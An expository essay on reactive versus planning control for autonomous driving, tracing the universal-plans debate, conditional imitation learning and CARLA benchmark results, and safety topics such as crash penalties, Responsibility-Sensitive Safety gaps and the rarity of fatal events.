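In a changing world, an agent plans in a loop. It predicts and compares the outcomes of possible courses, carries out only the first part of the best one, then observes the new situation and starts again. A car might compare a few dozen paths over the next five seconds, follow the best for a tenth of a second, and then repeat the calculation. Replanning keeps prediction errors from building up because each round starts from a fresh observation. If a cyclist brakes unexpectedly, the car follows its outdated plan for only a tenth of a second.

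Replanning after every action can also keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) gives an example that amounts to two switches, p and q, where the goal is to turn p on. The planner returns a valid but wasteful plan to flip q and then turn p on. The agent flips q and replans, and its new plan is to flip q back and then turn p on. It can continue like this forever without touching p, even though every plan would work if completed. The agent avoids this loop if its planner always finds the shortest plan, or if it remembers its previous plan and finishes it.

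### Can designers work out the plan in advance?

Planning takes time, which is scarce in traffic. If a planner always chooses the same action in a given situation, designers could in principle compute all its choices beforehand and store them. Howard's theorem shows that such a set of choices exists for any fully observed decision process. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued over whether anyone could build one for a realistic task.

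Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed generating a robot's reactions automatically. Classical planners took a starting situation and a goal and produced a sequence of actions, which could fail as soon as something unexpected happened. Schoppers's planner took only a goal and produced reactions for all anticipated situations, so the robot could carry on from whichever one it ended up in. His dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), describes universal plans as "making no assumptions whatever about the future".

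His test case was a robot stacking blocks on a table beside a mischievous baby. In a patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, he explained that the baby might knock down towers, grab blocks from the robot's hand or throw them at it. The robot can't predict what the baby will do, so it needs a response ready for whatever happens.

Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the store of responses would be far too large. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n situations. Even if its only decision is whether to act, there are 2^(2^n) different universal plans.

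He then counted the electronic circuits that could represent them. With n sensors and g logic gates, at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits are possible for this one decision. Setting the two counts equal shows that a typical universal plan needs on the order of 2^n gates. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, and thirty give more than a billion. The basic Doom agent saw 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^2,124 possible screens.

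Ginsberg also doubted that stored reactions could produce sensible behaviour around the baby. If the baby keeps moving the first block while a person fetches the second, the person soon stops repeating the routine and might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. Schoppers's rules exclude the bathroom, because the robot may not touch the baby and cannot keep anything out of the baby's reach. But the general point applies to roads, where a driver who meets the same obstruction for the third time may need to try something new.

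Ginsberg thought approximate stored plans were reasonable for playing a video game, where speed matters, but objected to them for tasks in which an agent could do better by thinking longer. His objection, made nearly three decades before the Doom competition, is close to the argument that success in shooters is little evidence of success in driving. He also accepted that agents could plan in advance for "all the reasonably likely contingencies", but thought covering every situation was impractical.

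### Structure, memory and the size of the table

David Chapman had helped build Pengi, a program that played a video game without making plans. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), he replied that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure. He pointed out that Ginsberg's reasoning would also make vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image would need a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels.

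Chapman demonstrated this on one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in at least 9! = 362,880 ways, and a table would need a separate entry for each. Chapman's program, Blockhead, solved a version with 45 blocks and about 10^56 arrangements, using a decision circuit of only 152 gates. To dig out a block, Blockhead moved the blocks on top of it to the table, regardless of which blocks they were, so vast numbers of arrangements required the same action.

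Blockhead's 152 gates relied on a separate visual system that found blocks and moved a few markers around the image. This system had direct access to the simulated blocks instead of having to process real pixels. Ginsberg had already complained that such problems become easy if designers supply the right sensors. Blockhead shows that a policy can be small even when the number of situations is huge, but it does not show how a robot would extract the few facts that matter from raw images.

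Both of Chapman's programs also had memory. Blockhead's markers recorded which block it was copying and where the new stack was, and Chapman insisted that Pengi was not reactive. A program can therefore have memory without planning. An agent could use a similar marker to keep track of where the child went.

Schoppers replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) that stored reactions save time but take up more space. He found both extremes of this trade-off undesirable but thought it worth using more storage. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg saw some common ground in the distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that store answers for only some situations.

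Jonsson and colleagues later made the trade-off precise. They asked for a universal plan that always reaches the goal when it is reachable, where the time needed to consult the plan and the memory it takes up grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. For planning problems in general, no such plan exists unless there is a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of complexity classes, and most theorists believe it does not collapse.

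The task becomes trivial if the policy can be either large or slow. An exponentially large decision tree gives a fast answer in every situation. A small program can do the same job slowly by searching for a shortest plan at every step and taking its first action, as in the planning loop. Jonsson and colleagues' result covers planning problems as a whole, so particular tasks, perhaps including most driving, may still have policies that are small, fast and good.

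The roboticist Rodney Brooks supported reactive control on different grounds. He built mobile robots from layers of simple connections between sensors and motors, with no central model of their surroundings. He argued that a robot can look at the world again whenever it needs to, and that a fresh look is never out of date. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his criticism of the belief that robots need an objective model of "individuated entities, tracked and identified over time". It also quotes his remark that critics often took him to reject all representation.

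Brooks's approach works well for things the robot can look at again. The child behind the van is an exception, because looking again shows only the van. To allow for her, the driver has to keep track of her while she is out of sight, even if a single marker in memory is enough.

Chapman thought planning required so much computation, and reactive systems looked ahead so little, that even a combination of the two would be useless. Robotics groups built such hybrids anyway, with fast reactive layers beneath a slower planner, and ran them on many kinds of robot.

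### Neural networks as compressed tables

Neural networks are a newer answer to Ginsberg's objection. A network computes an action from a fixed set of weights instead of storing a separate entry for each situation, so it can respond to images it has never seen. This works when similar images mostly require similar actions, which is the kind of structure Chapman had in mind. The 2016 Doom agent could not have stored an entry for every possible screen, yet it chose actions well enough to win and fast enough to keep up with the game.

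The compression can fail where a small difference in the input changes the right action. Ginsberg's example was chess, where moving one piece by one square may call for a completely different reply. On a street, a child's shoe visible beneath the van may occupy only a few pixels, but it should change the car's speed. Nothing guarantees that a given network can represent the best policy or that training will find it. The Doom agent's failure with new wall textures suggests that some of the regularities it had learned were the wrong ones.

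Ginsberg's calculation also assumed that the current sensor readings are enough to determine the right action, which is not true in the van example. A table with an entry for every possible camera frame would still give both histories the same speed. A table with an entry for every possible history would be vastly larger, since one minute at ten frames a second contains 600 frames. A network with recurrent memory avoids this by learning a short summary of the past, much like an approximate belief state. The network has to learn to keep information about the child in that summary, which is difficult if such children hardly ever appear in the training data.

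It is also hard to know when a stored policy is wrong. Ginsberg discussed a proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson for marking some entries in the table "plan", so that the agent would react in familiar situations and stop to plan in the others. Ginsberg accepted that this would work, but only if someone had explicitly labelled the situations that needed planning. An ordinary policy network has no such labels, so it outputs a steering angle even for a street unlike any in its training.

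## Destinations and routes: game-proven learning in a simulated city

At a junction, the same view can require a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on the destination. Remembering earlier frames does not help, because none of them shows where the passenger wants to go.

The ambiguity also spoils training. Imitation learning assumes that each recorded image has one correct action. Suppose that half the recorded drivers at a T-junction steered left, at −0.5, and half steered right, at +0.5. A network that minimizes squared error will choose the steering value s that minimizes

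½(s + 0.5)² + ½(s − 0.5)² = s² + 0.25,

which is s = 0. It will go straight ahead, which none of the drivers did. Dean Pomerleau had met a related problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, an early neural network for steering. At a fork, he wrote, it might output "two widely discrepant travel directions, one for each choice", and its steering often swung between them.

### Conditional imitation learning

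Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by telling the network what the driver intended. They write the expert's action as a = E(o, h), where o is the observation and h stands for everything in the driver's mind, including the destination. A camera cannot record h, so they added a command c that conveys the useful part of it. Training then adjusts the network F to minimize

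Σ_i ℓ(F(o_i, c_i), a_i),

where ℓ measures the squared error in steering and acceleration. The four commands were to follow the road, or to turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. A human drove for two hours in Town 1 of the CARLA simulator and pressed buttons on the steering wheel to record each intention. For about 12 minutes of that time, software pushed the steering off course, so that the network could learn from the driver's corrections.

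Codevilla and colleagues tried two ways of using the command. In the first, the command was an extra input, which the network could learn to ignore. In the second, each command had its own output branch. A shared part of the network, J, processes the image and the car's speed, and command k selects branch A_k, so the action is A_k(J(image, speed)). The left-turn branch learns only from examples with the left-turn command.

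They tested the networks on 50 trips of at least 1 km in each of two towns, the second of which was new to the networks. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the goal in time.

| Input besides image and speed | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 26 |
| An arrow pointing to the goal | 24 | 30 |
| Command as an extra input | 78 | 52 |
| Command as a switch between branches | 88 | 64 |

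Giving the network an accurate arrow to the goal hardly helped, and cars with the arrow eventually left the road to take a short cut. To choose which way to go at the next junction from the arrow, the network would have needed the layout of streets outside its view, so it needs a route rather than just a destination.

The network with no goal drove 5.76 km between infractions in Town 1, compared with 2.34 km for the network with branches. Codevilla and colleagues explain that the network with no goal could take the easiest way out of each junction. Its better result is less impressive because it didn't have to reach a destination.

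They also trained a one-fifth-scale robotic truck on two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area. The truck received only the current image and a command sent by a person over remote control. On a course with 14 intersections, the version with branches missed no turns in three runs and needed an average of 0.67 human interventions per run.

This method divides driving between a route planner, which decides where to turn, and a reactive network, which steers and brakes. Route planners often use a search algorithm called A*. For each junction n it has reached, A* adds the length of the shortest known path there, g(n), to an estimate of the remaining distance, h(n), such as the straight-line distance to the goal. It always extends the path with the smallest total. If h(n) never overestimates the remaining distance, A* finds a shortest route. A* does plan ahead, but it takes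 little computation because the map needs one entry per junction and can leave out traffic.

### Three drivers in CARLA

In their 2017 experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave all three systems the same A* planner. It used the car's position and goal to advise the car to turn left, turn right or keep straight at each intersection. It did not describe the shape of the road, so it gave less information than an ordinary satnav.

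The first system was a modular pipeline, the usual design for automated cars at the time. One network labelled the pixels of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or fixed object, and another estimated whether the car was at an intersection. Handwritten rules switched between five modes, such as following the road or stopping for a hazard, and set points for the car to pass through. A conventional controller operated the steering and pedals, with a target speed of 20 km/h.

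The second system was a conditional imitation network trained on about 14 hours of recorded driving. According to the paper's main text, the drivers were human, but according to its supplement, 80% of the recordings came from an automated driver that could read the positions of other road users directly from the simulator.

The third system used A3C, the reinforcement learning method that had come second to direct future prediction in the Doom battles. It received the two latest images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance from the goal, any collision damage and the planner's command. It trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving, which was roughly twenty times as much driving as the imitation network had trained on.

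Every system faced four tasks. In the first and easiest, the goal was straight ahead on an empty street, on average 200 m away in the training town. The second required one turn, over about 400 m. In the third, "navigation", the destination could be anywhere and was on average 770 m away. The fourth added cars and pedestrians to navigation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather set, but they probably repeated them in each type of weather, because the percentages are too fine to come from 25 episodes. A trip succeeded if the car arrived within the time needed to drive the best route at 10 km/h. Each cell below gives the success rates of the pipeline, the imitation network and A3C, in that order.

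| Task | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98 / 95 / 89 | 100 / 98 / 86 | 92 / 97 / 74 | 50 / 80 / 68 |
| One turn | 82 / 89 / 34 | 95 / 90 / 16 | 61 / 59 / 12 | 50 / 48 / 20 |
| Navigation | 80 / 86 / 14 | 94 / 84 / 2 | 24 / 40 / 3 | 47 / 44 / 6 |
| Navigation in traffic | 77 / 83 / 7 | 89 / 82 / 2 | 24 / 38 / 2 | 44 / 42 / 4 |

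With so few episodes, the gap between 83% and 77% in traffic could easily be chance, but A3C's 7% is too low to be explained that way. All three systems did much worse at navigation in the new town. New weather made little difference to the pipeline and the imitation network, probably because they had trained in several kinds of weather but only one town.

These rates measure only whether the car arrived, so it could hit things on the way and still succeed. In traffic in the training town, the imitation network collided with another car about every 3.3 km, and the pipeline about every 16 km. A3C strayed into the opposite lane every 180 m and hit a fixed object every 420 m, though it hit pedestrians about as rarely as the pipeline did. The cars were also allowed to ignore traffic lights and speed limits, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a system could drive legally.

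### Why the reinforcement learner failed

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether A3C scored low because the software was faulty or because 10 million steps are too few to learn anything in a three-dimensional world. They trained a copy of the agent in a Doom maze for the same number of steps. It scored 65 out of 100, compared with the 60 that Dosovitskiy and Koltun had reported for A3C after 50 million steps.

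The maze task involved no shooting and no destination. The agent's health fell steadily, and it had to collect health kits and avoid poison, using three buttons in episodes of at most a minute. A3C did well, scoring 65, although direct future prediction had reached 84. With the same amount of practice, A3C did very badly in a simulated city, which is direct evidence that success in a game does not guarantee success at driving, even in simulation.

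The control does not show why the method failed, but traffic explains little of the result. Most of the decline occurred on empty streets, where A3C's success rate fell from 89% to 34% when the trip included a single turn. Traffic can account only for the final drop from 14% to 7%.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest several causes, including too little training, since researchers often train such agents for hundreds of millions of steps. Later work supports this explanation. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues raised a reinforcement learner's score on a harder CARLA test from 31 to 64 out of 100 by increasing its training from 10 million to 300 million steps. They also used larger training batches and gave the learner an accurate overhead view of its surroundings instead of camera images.

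Another suggested cause is a lack of tuning. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and earlier work with A3C tried 50 combinations per environment. CARLA ran too slowly for a search that large, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose their settings from the literature and from exploratory runs in mazes, which may have given the Doom copy an advantage.

They also trained A3C without data augmentation, the random changes in brightness, blur and noise they applied to the imitation network's images. This may help explain why A3C did even worse in the new town, but it can't explain much of its failure in the town where it trained.

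Finally, a city is harder to interpret visually and a car is harder to control. A Doom character can turn on the spot, whereas a car has momentum and must follow a curve. Later reinforcement learning improved on the low scores. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports 100% on the traffic task in the training town and weather, using a version of the benchmark rebuilt for a newer version of CARLA.

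Training perception separately seems to have made much of the difference. Toromanoff and colleagues first taught the vision part of their network to recognize roads, obstacles and traffic lights from labelled images, then froze it and trained the rest with reinforcement learning. On a harder test that they designed, agents trained this way crossed 62% of intersections. Agents that learned to see from the reward alone crossed fewer than 10%, though their training stopped after half as many steps.

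The reward in the 2017 experiment may also have hindered A3C. It gave one point for each metre of progress toward the goal and took away two points when the car moved fully into the opposite lane. But it counted only changes, so the car lost no more points for staying in that lane and got the two points back when it left. This may partly explain why A3C spent so much time on the wrong side of the road.

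None of these explanations concerns reactivity. The imitation network used only a single image, the car's speed and a command, yet it had the highest success rate in traffic in the training town and weather. A3C used two images and did far worse. The successful agent of 2019 used four consecutive frames, covering less than half a second of driving, and did not search. The experiment is therefore evidence against assuming that a training method will transfer from games to driving with little extra work. It doesn't show that a reactive policy cannot drive, at least when a planner chooses the turns and traffic lights are not enforced.

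### What driving networks receive as a goal

Current systems mostly keep the division between planner and driver. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), recent networks receive either a command or a target point, a spot on the route given as coordinates relative to the car. In CARLA, the test software takes both from a list of points about a metre apart along the route. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) adds a third option, instructions in ordinary language.

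A network that receives a navigation command as an input may not follow it. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tested planners at about 1,500 recorded intersections, giving them every command that the road layout allowed. Hydra-MDP, a leading planner that picks from thousands of candidate paths, ended up on the commanded route only 70% of the time. Its training data paired each scene with only the command that the human driver had followed, so the network could often predict the turn from the scene without using the command.

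Wu and colleagues added training examples that paired the same intersection with different commands. Compliance with the commands rose in all four planners they tested, and in their own it rose from 74% to 88%. Scores for safety and general driving quality fell, which they attribute to turning being harder than going straight.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the commands given to a network named Transfuser on NAVSIM. This benchmark uses recorded real drives and scores a plan for the next four seconds. Transfuser scored 84.0 with correct commands, 84.4 with no commands and 84.7 with random ones. A high score on such a test is almost no evidence that a car can reach a chosen destination.

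Networks tend to follow target points too closely. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that when the target lay in the next lane, their baseline network steered hard toward it and ignored obstacles and traffic. They reduced the problem by changing how the target entered the network and by also supplying the previous and next targets.

Steering toward a target point can also account for much of a car's benchmark score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a simulated car that used no sensor data and drove toward the target point at a constant 5 metres per second. On ten CARLA routes, it scored 48.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, compared with 53.4 and 52.4 for two well-known networks, UniAD and VAD. The test software often replaced a network's own steering with steering toward the target. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues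 stopped this, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. Some of a network's score may therefore come from the route information it is given rather than from its own driving skill.

### Lane changes, closures and pick-up points

Real routes require decisions that the 2017 commands could not express. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in the right-hand lane of a busy road and must turn left in 400 m. The turn is 29 seconds away, but the car may need to start changing lanes now. Hua and colleagues point out that the command at this stage is usually "go forward", so in the recordings used to train a network, the human driver changes lanes for no apparent reason.

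They replaced the command with a path covering the next 40 m and turn-by-turn guidance, including the distance to the current manoeuvre and what comes after it. Their network's NAVSIM score rose from 86.1 to 88.2. Most of the gain came from the path, which gave 87.7 on its own, even though it reaches only about three seconds ahead at 50 km/h. NAVSIM scores four-second plans, so it is poorly suited to measuring the value of preparing for a turn half a minute away. Networks can evidently learn some of this preparation without human examples, since the self-play policies that Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu almost always turned from the correct lane in specially constructed tests.

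If the car cannot change lanes in time, it should usually miss the turn. The planner can find another route from the new position that takes a few minutes longer, whereas cutting across traffic may cause a crash. The driving network must therefore be able to not follow a command. *SafeDriveVLA* describes tests of this ability, in which following the navigation signal would be unsafe in the current scene.

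When the driver detects cones closing a street, it needs to pass that information to the planner, which holds the map. In the 2017 design, instructions went only from the planner to the driver, so A* would keep routing the car along the closed street because it was still on the map. A better system would report the blockage, remove the street from the map and search again. It would also have to store the closure, or the new route might lead round the block and back to the same cones. The car must also recognize the closure, and driverless taxis have sometimes entered closed lanes.

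Picking up a passenger makes the destination uncertain. In the CARLA tasks, the goal was a fixed point on the road, but a car often cannot stop at the exact address a passenger gives. It has to find a free and legal stretch of kerb nearby, preferably on the passenger's side of the street, and getting to that side may take another trip round the block. The map shows how long that detour would be, but only the car's sensors show where there is room to stop, so the system has to combine the planner's map with the driver's view to choose a space, which a target point can then mark.

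## Safety: rare events that cannot be undone

In the 2016 Doom competition, a bot that died reappeared and kept playing. In the first CARLA experiments, a collision during training only ended the episode, and another began. On a real street, a collision can kill someone, and that death cannot be undone.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when driving in traffic in the training town, the modular pipeline hit a pedestrian about every 19 km, the reinforcement learner every 18 km and the imitation network every 6 km. They point out that a car rarely has to brake or swerve for a pedestrian during training, so a network that learns from this experience gets little practice at avoiding pedestrians.

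### Averages, penalties and limits

Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and a policy with a good average can still cause an occasional disaster. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua give the example of overtaking in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016). If a crash has probability p and carries a penalty r, crashes lower the average reward by pr. When pr is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one.

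Suppose a car earns 1 point for a completed overtake and nothing for giving up. The table compares three policies, with invented numbers.

| Policy | Overtakes completed | Crashes | Average reward if r = 1,000 | If r = 100,000 | If r = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −999 |
| Careful | 90% | 1 in 10 million | 0.90 | 0.89 | −9.1 |
| Never overtake | 0% | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

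In every 100,000 attempts, the bold policy completes 9,000 more overtakes than the careful one and causes about one more crash. It therefore has the highest average score when the crash penalty is below about 9,100. When the penalty is above 9 million, never overtaking scores best. If the designer scored whole trips the same way, a large enough penalty would keep the car parked.

A designer can still have trouble choosing a penalty between those two, even though the range looks wide, because the crash probabilities are not known in advance and change during training. A beginner that crashes on one overtake in ten and completes the rest does better by not trying if the penalty is above 9, so it may give up overtaking before it has learned to do it safely.

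A huge penalty for crashing also slows learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a crash has probability p and penalty r, the variance of the reward grows roughly as pr². They argue that for a crash probability of one in a billion, r must be far more than a billion. With r = 10 billion, the variance is about 10^11, although every crash-free reward lies between −1 and 1. Estimating the average reward with a standard error of 0.01 would then take about 10^15 overtakes.

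Designers can instead set a limit on harm:

maximize average progress, subject to P(crash) ≤ δ.

If the limit δ is one in a million per overtake, the bold policy exceeds it and the careful one is the best of the three. The designer has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which is easier to discuss in public than how many overtakes a life is worth. Setting a limit is closely related to setting a penalty, because solving the constrained problem usually amounts to finding the penalty at which the policy just meets the limit.

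A limit on average risk also permits occasional recklessness. An agent that drove boldly on a randomly chosen one in eleven overtakes and carefully on the rest would average exactly one crash per million overtakes and complete 90.8% of them. It would satisfy the constraint and beat the careful policy. To prevent this, the designer has to restrict each action separately.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the restriction outside the learning system. In their design, a trained network chooses what they call desires, such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which cars to let through. A planner that involves no learning then looks for the short path that best fits those desires. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where it predicts another car will be at about the same time, so the restriction can only be as good as those predictions.

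*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested a similar idea in simulation. In those tests, agents that could choose only from a set of acceptable actions had no collisions, even when they chose at random. Training still improved their efficiency.

### Braking before the danger is visible

Safe driving often requires action before anything has gone wrong. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vt during the driver's reaction time t. If it then slows by a metres per second every second, it takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2. The total stopping distance is therefore

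d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 30 + 75 = 105 m to stop. At half that speed it needs 34 m.

Now suppose a parked van blocks the driver's view beyond 15 m. To be able to stop within that distance, the car must travel no faster than

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad) = −6 + √(36 + 180) = 8.7 m/s,

or about 31 km/h. At 50 km/h, it would cover 13.9 of the 15 m before the brakes took effect and would hit a stationary person at about 48 km/h. Someone who steps out closer than 15 m leaves even less room.

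Fast reactions, which helped the Quake agents beat people, are of limited use here. With the agents' reaction time of 258 milliseconds, the highest safe speed rises to 43 km/h. Even a driver who reacted instantly could not safely exceed 48 km/h.

These calculations also show when a crash becomes unavoidable. In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every possible sequence of actions leads to a crash. A car that can only brake, with a stationary obstacle at distance x, is in such a state when its braking distance, v²/(2a), is greater than x. At 30 m/s, the threshold is 75 m from the obstacle, or 2.5 seconds before impact if the car keeps its speed. If there is a free lane, the car may still be able to steer around the obstacle.

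Allowing for reaction time, the driver must notice the obstacle when it is at least 3.5 seconds away. The 2016 Doom agent's forecast, which reaches 3.66 seconds ahead, would be just long enough. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 180 m, or six seconds of travel, so an agent with the same forecast would start braking too late.

The decisive mistake therefore comes well before the crash. A learner penalized only on impact has to work out which of its earlier actions was to blame. The designer could also penalize unsafe speeds or gaps directly, but would then have to define what is unsafe.

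### A rule for following distance

The best-known definition is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They accept that no car can always avoid a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop surrounding cars from hitting it. Their rules are meant to ensure that a car following them never causes one. The rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding a crash where that is possible without causing another.

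The rule for following another car assumes a bad but plausible case. The car in front suddenly brakes at up to a_front. The car behind may speed up at a rate of up to a_accel during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a_rear or harder. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_rear) − v_f² / (2 a_front),

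or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a_accel = 2 m/s², a_rear = 6 m/s² and a_front = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 30 + 1 + 85.3 − 56.3 = 60 m, or two seconds of travel. This is shorter than the stopping distance of 105 m because the front car also needs room to stop.

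When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at a_rear or harder once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works is by induction. A car that starts with a safe gap has just enough room to respond properly at the moment the gap becomes unsafe, so it cannot hit the car in front before the situation is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof for motion along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

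The proof holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a_front, and the rear car can brake at a_rear on the road it is actually on. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap in the example becomes 71 m, and a car following at 60 m could hit it. Allowing for a front car that stops instantly would require a gap of 116 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such extreme caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values. Setting the parameters therefore raises the same difficulty as setting a crash penalty, but the parameters are in units that people can measure and debate.

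Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, object that the assumptions behind formal safety methods are hard to verify for every rare event in a complex environment. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticizes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because its rules, though they use the equations of motion, are not stated in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. It also notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

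Rules can also conflict. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light, harming nobody, to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether this was correct depends on how much the car endangered others and on whether the specification allows exceptions.

### Can a reactive network learn caution?

The calculations above require almost no memory and no search. The highest safe speed beside a van depends on how far the driver can see, and the RSS gap depends on the current speeds of two cars. A reactive network could learn to slow down beside parked vans just as it learns to slow down for a bend.

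Self-play can also provide the necessary practice. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* explains that it produces many dangerous interactions that are extremely rare in recordings of human driving. The project's designers randomly varied the weights on reward terms, such as collisions and comfort, for each simulated car in each episode. The network received these reward weights as input, so one policy could drive either cautiously or aggressively.

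A car can be careful near hidden hazards without planning. If it always slows down, it is safe without memory, though slower than it needs to be.

Even if a network can drive at any level of caution, someone must still choose the level, and the network must keep to it reliably. If it fails to slow for one van in a thousand, perhaps because of an unusual colour or shadow, a car that passes 100 vans a day will fail to slow for one about every ten days. Nearly all of these failures will be harmless, so neither the reward nor an ordinary test drive will reveal the fault. The objection therefore weakens the case against reactive policies specifically, but rare harm is a problem for every learned policy, including those with memory and planning.

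### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity". A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, how to adjust its weights. Most driving examples contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash, so they mainly add noise to this estimate.

Liu and Feng quantify the effect. Suppose a fraction 10^−k of the examples are safety-critical and the training adjustments from the others average out to zero. An estimate of the adjustment from all the examples then has at least 10^k times the variance of one that counts only the critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, training needs batches about a million times larger for an equally precise estimate.

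The factor of 10^k also depends on the simplifying assumption that the suggested adjustments are typically the same size for critical and ordinary examples. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the network's weights are still largely random. Even if the exact factor is wrong, the problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng report that standard methods for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to 1.

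Shooters hardly have this problem, since the Doom agent killed a monster every few seconds.

One remedy is to train only on the critical examples, but someone has to identify them. In an earlier version of their argument, *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that the network needs both crashes and near misses, in which the car did something that worked. They add that much of a crash recording may be irrelevant because the danger had not yet arisen. Deciding where to cut the recording is hard, since a car that hits a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s may have made its mistake more than 100 m earlier.

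Rarity also makes it difficult to build a warning system. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, observe that existing predictors of danger tend either to be too conservative or to miss dangerous events. Suppose a car checks for danger ten times a second, and one in a million of those moments is dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe ones would still produce about 36 false alarms an hour and one correct alarm about every 28 hours. A car that braked hard for every alarm would be unbearable to ride in and might cause rear-end collisions.

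### 275 million miles without a death

Rare events are hard both to learn from and to test for. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below F, this probability must be no more than 5%, so that a car as dangerous as the benchmark would have such a clean record at most one time in twenty. Solving (1 − F)^n = 0.05 gives

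n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

With F = 1.09 × 10^−8, n is 275 million miles, or about 440 million km. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A larger fleet would need less time but would still have to cover the same total distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they are 20% safer than human drivers, proving it at the same confidence level, with an 80% chance of success, takes 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that their 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. Less serious events require much less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate.

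A deathmatch is far too short to provide this kind of evidence. By the same formula, if a bot had survived all two hours of the 2016 competition, that would have shown only that its death rate was below about 1.5 per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at about one death per million hours of driving.

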